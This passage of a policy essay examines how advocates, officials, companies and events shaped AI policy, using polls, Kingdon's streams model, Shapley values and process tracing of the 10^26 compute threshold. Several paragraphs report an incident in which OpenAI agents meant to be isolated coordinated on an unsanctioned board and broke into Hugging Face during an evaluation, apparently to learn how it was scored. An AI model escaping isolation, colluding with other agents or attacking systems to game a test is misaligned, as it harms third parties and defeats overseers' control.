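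In *Shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), Schiff and Schiff explain that they sent the emails in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The stories were about subjects such as rivalry with China and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, and none involved extinction. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to respond. That is encouraging for advocates of any cause who arrive early, and it counts against the idea that officials would listen only to talk of innovation.

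A click on an email doesn't show that the issue reached the agenda, and a staffer may have been the one who clicked. But the emails were randomly assigned to offices, so a follow-up study could compare the bills that those offices later introduced. That would come much closer to measuring agenda-setting.

### Messages that raise or lower demand

More recent experiments have again tested the public. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI and the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and keener on subsidies for AI-enabled technology. These messages did reduce a demand on government, as the third face of power requires, although they favoured the industry. Nobody has shown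 that the effect lasts or that companies' real advertising produces it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a much larger change among people surveyed at a Harvard talk and discussion. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, if developers proceed unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Estimates changed most among those who knew least about the subject beforehand. But the study had no control group, and people who attend a talk on existential risk are hardly typical, as their starting estimate of 50% suggests.

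Advocates who test their messages have found that warning about extinction is a poor way to mobilise the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) recommends that campaigners talk about everyday harms instead, and argues that this would create "policy demand" for measures against AI risks in general. Another version of the paper, *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, reports a test on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

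### Whether the worry came before the campaigns

It is hard to tell whether advocates made the public worry about AI, because several events that could have raised concern happened within about six months. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause in March 2023, and leading scientists and chief executives signed a statement about extinction risk that May. A poll taken that summer can't separate their effects.

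Later polls also have few earlier ones to be compared with, because pollsters tend to ask about proposals that somebody has already made. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans on whether they supported slowing AI down or banning some advanced forms of it. Few people would have thought to ask that in 2019. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports one of the few surveys that began earlier, with waves in 2022 and 2023, but it covers local officials rather than the general public. The paper also cites a comparison in which American voters rated society-wide risks from AI as more likely and more serious than experts did, so the public was not simply repeating what experts believed.

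The content of people's worries is better evidence of their source than the dates are. If safety advocates had created the concern, it would probably resemble their own. But in March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs. It also found that people were using AI more while liking it less, so some of the concern may come from experience.

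The concern also extends beyond the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people in seven countries to choose between packages of AI policies with randomly varied features. They generally preferred safety to innovation and public rules to self-regulation by companies. An American movement could have influenced people in all seven countries, since its letters made news abroad, but a simpler explanation is that most people are cautious about powerful technology. Because the researchers wrote the options, though, the experiment can't show which questions people would have raised themselves.

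Wording makes a large difference to such results. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that support for oversight among 1,007 likely voters ranged from 59% to 78%, depending on how the question framed it. In the same poll, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, with little difference between the parties. It's hard to imagine many people disagreeing with that statement, and most of those who agreed had probably not thought about off switches before being asked.

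People who favour a rule when a pollster mentions it may still not care enough to press for it. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in contested districts in May to name the most important issue for Congress. Only 1% chose AI, but the same share chose housing, so a low figure on a question that allows one answer does not mean that people are indifferent.

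Asking the same questions repeatedly would help show when any change in opinion occurred. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the same core questions to about 1,300 adults in February and March and again in June and July. Between the two surveys, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, and Trump's order on frontier models fell through and was then revived. Any change in opinion could be a response to those events, to the campaigns about them, or to both.

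### What voters told pollsters in November

After the midterm elections, people on several sides cited exit polls as proof that AI had become a major issue. The polls asked different things:

- PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports the most important issue facing the country. About four in ten voters said the economy and three in ten the state of democracy.
- An NBC exit poll, which Gage quotes from Politico, found that 56% considered "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote.
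- CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue.

The 56% is compatible with the 1% in May because a voter can call several issues major factors but name only one as the most important. The 56% is also a poor measure of fear of AI itself, since it would include someone who was angry about an electricity bill but had no opinion about superintelligence.

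The NBC and CBS figures may not be independent either. In 2025 the research company SSRS conducted one exit poll for CBS News, NBC and four other news organisations. If they shared a poll again in 2026, both networks could be describing answers to the same question, and editors would have introduced the difference between "AI and data centers" and "AI data centers".

Votes on data centres themselves are clearer evidence. Gage counts 41 local ballot measures in ten states, and the industry lost 40 of them. CBS News found that most voters, including most Republicans, did not want a data centre in their community. The people whose proposals led to the 10^26 threshold had spent years on dangerous models, but data centres were the AI issue that did best at the ballot box.

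Commentators disagree about the wider effect. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The polls fit Hashim's view better, since most voters can call a factor major even if it changed no one's vote.

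### The contest over belief in autumn 2026

By then each side was accusing the other of manufacturing public opinion. The Trump administration was attacking effective altruism, and reports like Wang's alleged that safety funders had paid for and coordinated media coverage to win support for a slowdown. The administration's critics replied that its attack distracted from concerns the public really held.

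No one disputes that safety funders pay for journalism, including the centre where Justen works. But funding alone doesn't show editorial control. Evidence of that would be documents showing that a funder chose stories, saw drafts before publication or got an article dropped. Without such documents, a researcher could compare articles by funded reporters with those by unfunded colleagues at the same newspaper. Even a clear difference might only mean that the funder had picked reporters who already found the subject important. It would still be worth knowing that funding influenced which stories got written, even if no one told journalists what to say.

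Coordination is easier to find. In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious tested messages on groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions on dials as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails" that begins with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, moves on to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and only then turns to future catastrophes.

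A critic could fairly call this a script, but it is also ordinary campaigning, and the industry's side campaigned too. The newsletter Transformer reported that the pro-industry group Build American AI had spent at least half a million dollars on advertisements to build a list of more than 500,000 supporters.

Neither the script nor the list shows that anybody changed their mind. The Engagious narrative opens with what people already worried about, so the campaigners were following public opinion at least as much as leading it. This weakens the allegation that they invented the concern, but it lends some support to the narrower complaint that people who sign up because of data centres may be counted as supporters of a slowdown.

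Election spending is also weak evidence of persuasion. Gage reports that political committees focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the midterms, of which $44.4 million came from committees that favoured safety rules or were hostile to the industry and $27.9 million from those on the industry's side. Two of the anti-industry groups targeted a total of ten candidates, and all ten lost. But most of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the swing to Democrats.

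The Anthropic-funded network backed candidates from both parties, so its results offer a rough way to separate the effect of party from the effect of money. The Democrats it backed won and the Republicans mostly lost, as one would expect if party mattered much more than the network's money.

The administration's campaign could have a larger effect than any of these messages if it turns AI safety into a partisan issue. In March, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) described AI as an issue that had not strongly polarised advanced democracies. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff 2026) examines what might change that, using a survey of 129 state legislators and debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. A president who calls a movement the enemy gives his supporters a reason to reject its proposals without considering them. Polls show little sign of this so far, and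 Republicans have favoured an off switch almost as much as Democrats have.

### Three pictures of the future

A message can also influence policy by making some options look sensible and others irrelevant, even if nobody becomes more or less concerned. The Alder Falls council will discuss speed limits and crossing guards if it thinks of the quarry trucks as a traffic problem, and dust covers and air monitors if it thinks of them as a health problem. Both discussions are open and sincere, but the first would probably never cover air quality.

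Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, make this kind of argument about AI. They borrow Sheila Jasanoff's idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared and publicly performed vision of a desirable future that science and technology will help bring about. They then compare one text from each of three camps, looking at the future it describes, the people it presents as valuable, the role it gives to science, and how much it suggests people can still change.

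| Text | Picture of the future | What then seems sensible |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The Problem* (2025) | Superintelligent AI wipes out humanity unless governments act | Global controls and an "off switch" for its development |
| Marc Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | Technology and markets bring abundance | Getting regulators out of the way |
| Distributed AI Research Institute, *Research Philosophy* (2022) | AI deepens existing injustice unless communities take charge | Research led by those communities, and a right to refuse harmful systems |

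Oldenburg and Papyshev think all three texts treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the writer's own remedy. They argue this leaves little room for governments to try a policy, see how it works and adjust it. They find the same thinking in official policy. In their reading, the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order equates more computation with more danger and reduces governance to "technical containment", which pushes aside questions about labour and economics.

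This plausibly explains why officials who picture AI risk as a very large model would overlook small hiring programs. The order as a whole is a poor example, however, because other sections dealt with workers, discrimination and privacy. The scaling research that Buchanan and colleagues were reading in 2020 also gave officials a source, unrelated to manifestos, for the link between compute and capability.

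The charge of fatalism is less convincing. Anyone who recommends a policy believes things will go worse without it, and saying "unless we act, this will happen" implies that people can prevent it. The text about community-led research even asserts the right not to build a system at all, which is close to the opposite of treating the future as settled.

The study also can't show that any of these texts influenced a government. *The Problem* dates from 2025, so it cannot have shaped the order Biden signed in 2023, although its authors' institute had been making similar arguments for years. A single manifesto also represents a whole camp poorly. The institute wants an international halt, while other safety advocates proposed the reporting rule that the order more closely resembles. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that it is "unclear how exactly these ideas enter the policymakers' imaginaries",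 and suggest interviewing the people involved.

An experiment could also test whether framing narrows the policies officials think of. A researcher could describe the same AI system to different officials as a security threat, a commercial opportunity or a source of injustice, then ask them to write down what the government should do. If the officials who read about security never mentioned workers, and the others did, the security framing would have narrowed what they thought of. The officials would have to write their own answers, because a list of policies would show them options they hadn't thought of.

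## Dividing credit among advocates, officials, companies and events

The political scientist John Kingdon rejected the idea of crediting a policy to whoever thought of it first. He interviewed people who dealt with federal health and transport policy, 247 interviews in all between 1976 and 1979, and found that ideas came from many places and could usually be traced to someone earlier. SuperSummary's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a study guide to Kingdon's 1984 book, calls this an infinite regress.

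Credit for the compute threshold in Executive Order 14110 is hard to divide. Before *Frontier AI Regulation* named 10^26 operations, Yonadav Shavit had published a similar rule without a number. Shavit could measure training runs by compute because other researchers had worked out the scaling laws by 2020. Those researchers needed fast, cheap chips, and video game players had paid for much of the chips' early development. It would be unreasonable to credit video game players with the order, but it is hard to say exactly where to stop tracing the causes back.

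Kingdon asked instead why officials take up an idea when they do.

### Problems, policies and politics

His answer involves three "streams", so called because each runs mostly on its own. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem, perhaps because of a new statistic or a disaster. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, staff changes, pressure from organised groups and swings in the national mood. A major change becomes possible when the three come together in a brief "window of opportunity" (Cairney and Zahariadis 2016, *Multiple streams analysis*), but most windows close before anybody uses them.

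People often develop policy solutions before there is a problem to attach them to. In a passage reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can*, Kingdon describes specialists trying out their ideas "by going to lunch, circulating papers, publishing articles, holding hearings", sometimes for years. The ideas combine and compete, and those that survive tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to other specialists and to elected officials. People he calls policy entrepreneurs invest time, money or reputation in a proposal. He writes that "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand".

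A proposal can also help keep a problem on the agenda, because policymakers may lose interest in a problem that nobody knows how to solve. When President Bill Clinton tried to reform health care in 1993, the problem was prominent and the politics were favourable, but specialists had not agreed on a proposal, and the issue had trouble moving from general discussion to a decision.

Compute reporting met Kingdon's conditions for survival fairly well. Developers could do the calculation, few companies would have to do it, and the president could act under an existing statute. He probably couldn't have required licences that way. So the order could have required reports rather than licences even if nobody had been especially persuasive.

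Kingdon also found that the president, his staff and his appointees came up as important in 94% of the interviews, and the news media in only 26%. Academics and other researchers had more effect on the options officials considered than on which subjects they took up. If AI policy works the same way, AI safety advocates should have had more influence over how the government selected models than over its decision to do something about AI.

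But whether something counts as a subject or an option depends on the wording. Requiring developers to report their largest training runs is one option under the subject of AI, but it can also be called a new subject, since no federal rule had addressed it before. An advocate who wants credit for setting the agenda will define the subject narrowly, as reporting, while an official who wants that credit will define it broadly, as AI.

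A more general weakness of Kingdon's account is that anyone can find three streams in a policy once it has passed. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 studies that applied the idea between 2000 and 2014, and they worry that it remains a flexible metaphor whose parts researchers cannot measure. Kingdon's account also has no rule for dividing credit, which requires asking what would have happened without each contributor.

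### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, something caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* calls it by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal and injury law. It also suits advocacy, since donors presumably want to know whether a grant made any difference.

The test fails when several causes would each have been enough. Suppose two people light separate fires, which merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed. Removing just one fire would not have saved the house, so by this test neither fire caused the damage. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time, so by the same test neither gets any credit for it.

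The opposite error occurs when every contributor is necessary. Sempere describes two donors who each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit. If either donor had withheld the money, there would be no project, so each can truthfully report a contribution of 15. Similarly, if several foundations each funded a necessary part of a campaign, each could claim the campaign's whole success in its annual report.

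Courts do hold both fire-starters liable, and legal scholars have proposed repairs to the test. Under one, an act counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that would together have been sufficient. Both fires pass. Under another, the act must have been a "substantial factor". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that this works "mostly because it does not say enough to get itself into trouble". Under a third, an act counts if the outcome would only have been less likely without it. This version suits lobbying well, since a memo that raised the chance of a reporting rule from 30% to 50% counts even if nobody can prove that the rule depended on it.

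Credit also depends on timing. If an advocate's memo reaches an official on Monday and a company's identical memo arrives on Friday, the law would usually treat the memo that actually produced the result as the cause. The advocate would get the credit, even though the official would have had the same proposal by Friday.

### Credit over every order of arrival

Suppose that a question reaches the agenda if and only if officials are receptive and there is either pressure from advocates or a public shock. When all three are present, either the advocates or the shock would have been enough without the other, but the question would not have reached the agenda without receptive officials. The but-for test therefore gives officials all the credit and gives none to the advocates or the shock.

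The Shapley value is another way to divide the credit, which Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the gains from cooperation in game theory. Imagine the three contributors arriving one at a time. The credit goes to whichever arrival gets the question onto the agenda. There are six possible orders:

| Order of arrival | Arrival that puts the question on the agenda |
|---|---|
| Officials, advocates, shock | Advocates |
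| Officials, shock, advocates | Shock |
| Advocates, officials, shock | Officials |
| Advocates, shock, officials | Officials |
| Shock, officials, advocates | Officials |
| Shock, advocates, officials | Officials |

Officials make the difference in four of the six orders, so their average contribution is 2/3. Advocates and the shock get 1/6 each. Sempere reports the same split for an organisation that could have hired either of two qualified applicants.

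Officials do well because nothing can replace them. If there were *n* sources of pressure, any one of them sufficient, officials would make the difference unless they arrived first. Their share would be *n*/(*n* + 1), and each source would get 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)). With seven sources, officials would get 87.5%. (Sempere gives 85.71% for an employer with seven applicants, which is the right answer for six.)

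Shapley derived this average from a set of conditions, listed in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, and it is the only way of dividing the credit that satisfies them all. The shares must add up to the whole, and a contributor who never makes a difference must get nothing. Interchangeable contributors must get equal shares. A contributor's share of two achievements taken together must equal the sum of their shares of each.

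The calculation still requires an estimate of what would have happened under every combination of contributors, including those that never occurred, such as 2023 without ChatGPT. It also gives every order of arrival the same weight, regardless of the real order. A historian might reasonably disagree with this, but Sempere considers it a virtue because an organisation can't increase its credit by waiting until its partners have committed.

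The shares also depend on how one counts the contributors. Suppose two government offices must both be receptive. There are now 24 possible orders, and advocates make the difference in only two of them, when they arrive after both offices but before the shock. Their share falls from 1/6 to 1/12, although they have done the same work. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity that reminds people to get vaccinated gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one body, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten. If the shock counts as background rather than as a contributor, on the grounds that an event can't deserve credit, officials get all the credit and advocates get none.

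Sempere, who admits to "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship", recommends that charities use Shapley values to choose their projects. This is harder to accept, because in the worked case advocates get 1/6 of the credit for an outcome that would have happened without them. An organisation trying to maximise its share could therefore gain credit by duplicating other people's work. It seems better to use the Shapley value to divide credit for past outcomes and the but-for test to decide what to fund next.

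The largest changes in the answer come from what one believes the question needed:

| What the question needed to reach the agenda | Advocates' but-for credit | Advocates' Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive officials, plus either advocates or a shock | None | 1/6 |
| Receptive officials, advocates and a shock | All of it | 1/3 |
| Receptive officials and a shock | None | 0 |

Kingdon's account resembles the middle row, because a shock has no effect if nobody has a proposal ready. A researcher can't determine by arithmetic which row describes 2023 and has to look for evidence in the case itself.

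### Process tracing and the number 10^26

Researchers who use process tracing to study a single case look for evidence that would be more likely if one explanation were true than if another were. Evidence that fits both equally well is not a reason to favor either one, however striking it looks.

For example, the figure 10^26 appears in both the advocates' texts and the order. The probabilities here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose a researcher initially gives a probability of 0.3 that the order's drafters took their threshold from the advocates. The probability of an exact match is 0.6 if they did, because they might have adjusted the figure, and 0.1 if they did not.

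Out of 100 imaginary cases like this one, the advocates influenced the threshold in 30, and the numbers match in 18 of those. In the other 70 they had no influence, but the numbers match anyway in seven. The advocates had influence in 18 of the 25 matches, so the probability of influence has risen from 0.3 to 0.72.

Suppose the drafters and the advocates had a shared source, such as published estimates of existing models' training compute. If this raises the probability of a coincidental match from 0.1 to 0.4, the numbers match in 28 of the 70 cases without influence. The probability of influence given a match is then 18/46, or about 0.39, so the researcher has learned very little from the match.

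How likely officials were to choose the same number as the advocates by coincidence depends on what they had already decided. An official who had settled on compute and wanted a power of ten had perhaps three serious candidates, so a coincidence is quite likely. It is much less likely if the official was still choosing among compute, tests of what models can do and numbers of users. Buchanan's account of officials who had believed in compute since 2020 therefore makes the matching number weaker evidence of the advocates' influence.

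Counting the same clue twice can also inflate the probability. Alstott gave the same figure to the Senate in September 2023. If the researcher treated his testimony as a new clue with the original likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.1, the probability would rise from 0.72 to 0.94. But if he got the figure from *Frontier AI Regulation*, his testimony shows only that it was popular among advocates, and the probability should stay at about 0.72.

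The similar wording about "deception" and "obfuscation" is better evidence, but it doesn't show that the paper influenced the choice of what to regulate. The drafters could have consulted the paper for a definition long after making that choice.

Some experts on advocacy would object to putting numbers on this. The Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes Steve Teles and Mark Schmitt as arguing that evaluating advocacy is "a form of trained judgment" rather than a scientific method. They have a point, since 0.72 sounds far more precise than the guesses behind it. The calculation is still useful because it shows which guess matters most. In this example, that guess is the probability of a coincidence, which accounts of the advocates' success seldom discuss.

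### What else put AI on the agenda

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the most obvious alternative to advocacy as an explanation for governments' interest in AI. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 had no compute threshold, but the version legislators adopted three years later included one. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a 2023 article by Kevin Roose in The New York Times introduced AI to a new group of non-technical people.

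ChatGPT explains why governments paid attention to AI better than it explains which policy questions they took up. People all over the world used it, yet only a few governments responded with rules based on compute. Research on Congress is consistent with this. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that public attention on social media led policymakers' attention to AI's economic side but not to its ethical implications. Public excitement can apparently make politicians talk about AI without determining which aspects they talk about.

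In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency to license the most capable models. Such requests made it easier for officials to act, because it is hard to call a reporting rule hostile to business when a leading company has asked for something stricter.

Signé also summarises work by Khanal and colleagues, who call the largest technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs". These companies can draw attention to one problem instead of another, present their own products as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research. In one example, companies highlighted the regulation of generative AI over AI ethics. If that is right, the companies caused some of the narrowing that critics blame on safety advocates. The companies' influence is hard to separate from the advocates' in 2023, when company employees co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*. But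 Altman asked for licences and the order required reports, so the companies were not simply dictating terms.

**Competition with China.** The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared, when there was hardly any public interest in AI. Buchanan recalls that the world was preoccupied with COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine, and that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, gave Buchanan's small group "a lot of rope". A few convinced officials, a patient superior and a foreign rival were enough to bring a policy about compute to a decision. This contradicts the worked case's assumption that someone outside government always has to press for a policy.

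The rivalry is a weaker explanation for the reporting rule because people have used it to argue both for and against oversight of American developers, as they did over Trump's order in May 2026.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR reported in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

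OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The Los Angeles Times reported in "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards" (November 2026) that the state considered the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The incident can't have influenced Trump's order on frontier models, which he had signed the month before. It could have helped Sanders and Casar's September bill to ban superintelligence, though people had been demanding a pause since 2023.

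Signé cites research by Thomas Birkland, who found that whether a disaster changes the agenda depends on the policy area and on whether organisations that can respond already exist. Clear causes and clear harm also help. The Hugging Face incident had a named culprit and a published investigation, and well-funded groups had been warning about something like it for years. Campaigners were testing messages about the break-in within weeks. If the same thing had happened in 2016, it might have been a story only for security specialists.

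### Ready proposals and urgent events

The dates only roughly fit the explanation that ChatGPT supplied the urgency in 2023 and advocates supplied the proposal, because the advocates had no finished proposal when the policy window opened. Shavit's scheme appeared four months after ChatGPT, without a number, and the number followed in July. The advocates built the proposal on older ideas about monitoring compute, and they had time to finish it because the window stayed open for at least eleven months.

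The nature of the event probably helped them too. ChatGPT amazed and worried people without causing any particular disaster, so it gave officials a reason to act but little idea of what to ask. At such a moment, someone with a specific suggestion can be unusually influential.

In the spring of 2026, by contrast, Anthropic's Mythos caused alarm specifically because it could find security flaws. Trump's order selected models by testing for that ability instead of using the compute threshold that advocates still had ready. So having a proposal ready wasn't enough when officials could take their criterion from the event itself. But the administration had also changed, and the new one had fewer friends among the advocates, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the event.

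The middle row of the last table seems the best approximation for the 2023 order. Without the advocates, officials who believed compute was important might well have produced some reporting rule, but perhaps later or with a different trigger. The advocates' share should therefore be somewhat below 1/3, though a more exact figure would not be justified.

### When advocates become officials

Credit is harder to divide between advocates and officials when the same person has been both. Buchanan argued for the importance of computing power in a 2020 article as a Georgetown academic, then acted on the idea from 2021 as a White House official. Assigning credit by person would mean putting him in a single category. It makes more sense to classify each act by the role the person held at the time, so that the article counts as outside influence and the export controls count as the work of an official.

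Funders and critics both like a stronger claim, that advocates made officials receptive by training them or paying for their research. In the worked case, this would mean that nothing happens without both advocates and officials, even if there is a shock. The shock would then add nothing, and the advocates' share would rise from 1/6 to 1/2. No other assumption in this example raises their share as much, so this one needs better evidence than a list of officials' former employers.

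A similar problem arises in law when a second person acts between the defendant's act and the harm. One condition for not holding the defendant responsible is that the second person acted independently of any motive the defendant supplied. By analogy, an outside group deserves more credit for an official's actions if it persuaded the official than if the official already agreed with it and only borrowed its figures.

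Credit also depends on who would have got the job instead. Buchanan named four colleagues who shared his belief in compute, so his absence alone might have changed little, though the absence of all five could have had a large effect. He also estimates that the government hired more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to build its AI capacity. Trying to trace each of their opinions to a teacher or a grant would lead back to Kingdon's problem of infinite regress.

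### Credit for harm and for displaced questions

Anyone who takes a share of the credit for a rule should take the same share of the blame for its drawbacks. If advocates get a third of the credit for the compute threshold, they should also get a third of the blame when it misses a dangerous model.

The but-for test makes blame easy to avoid. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and release it to the public. Together they do 10 million units of damage, but the first release alone would have done all of it. Each can say that the other nine would have caused the damage anyway. The Shapley value assigns each person responsibility for 1 million units.

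Credit is also harder to assign when putting one issue on the agenda displaces another. Suppose an agency has enough staff to write only one rule. A rule on frontier model reporting would produce 10 units of public benefit, and the rule it would displace, on biased hiring software, would produce 6. Advocates who persuade the agency to write the reporting rule have then added only 4 units. A critic who thinks the hiring rule was worth 15 would count a loss of 5. The critic and the advocates could agree on how much influence the advocates had and still disagree about whether it did any good.

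It is fair to subtract the value of a displaced rule from the advocates' credit only if the agency would otherwise have written that rule. Without this condition, critics could blame advocates for the loss of every good policy that never happened. Critics need plausible evidence of what the staff would have worked on, just as anyone alleging a nondecision needs a comparable case.

People who keep a safety rule off the agenda cause harm indirectly, by stopping something that would have prevented it. Legal theorists call this double prevention. A standard example is stopping a lifeguard from rescuing a swimmer, which courts often treat as causing the drowning. But when two people each do enough to stop a rescue, courts mostly hold neither liable, although they hold both liable when two people each start a fire big enough to cause the damage. By the reasoning in the rescue cases, two lobbyists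 who each did enough to defeat a rule might both escape blame. The Shapley value would give each of them half the blame, which seems closer to what most people would think.

### Records that would make a claim checkable

Better records would help divide the credit more than better formulas would, and the most useful records would be dated drafts of the 2023 order. If a draft from May already contained the 10^26 figure, the July paper could not have been the source of that figure, although an earlier private memo could have been. If the drafts used some other measure until August, the advocates' claim would be much stronger.

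Requests from officials would help to show who raised an issue first. If an official emailed RAND to ask "where should we set the compute threshold?", officials had already chosen the question. RAND would have largely introduced it if it had sent an unsolicited proposal and received a reply from someone who had never considered compute.

The options officials rejected are just as important, but hardly anyone claiming credit mentions them. A memo might compare thresholds based on compute, capabilities and user numbers, with comments in the margin. It could show whether anyone suggested covering hiring software in the same reporting rule, who objected and why.

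Researchers will have to wait for some of these records. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can request Biden's White House records from January 2030, five years after he left office, and he can keep confidential advice closed for up to twelve years. The Commerce Department already has to answer requests for its records, though it can withhold internal deliberations. RAND, GovAI and the companies could publish their drafts and emails now.

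Advocates could also create better evidence before the next decision. ODI's *Monitoring and evaluation of policy influence and advocacy* observes that development organisations are increasingly looking for ways to monitor what their advocacy achieves. A funder could ask each grantee for a sealed and dated statement of what it is proposing, who else is proposing it, and how likely officials are to adopt it if the grantee does nothing. Grantees would have an incentive to understate that likelihood, so the funder should also ask someone with no stake in the answer for the same estimate.
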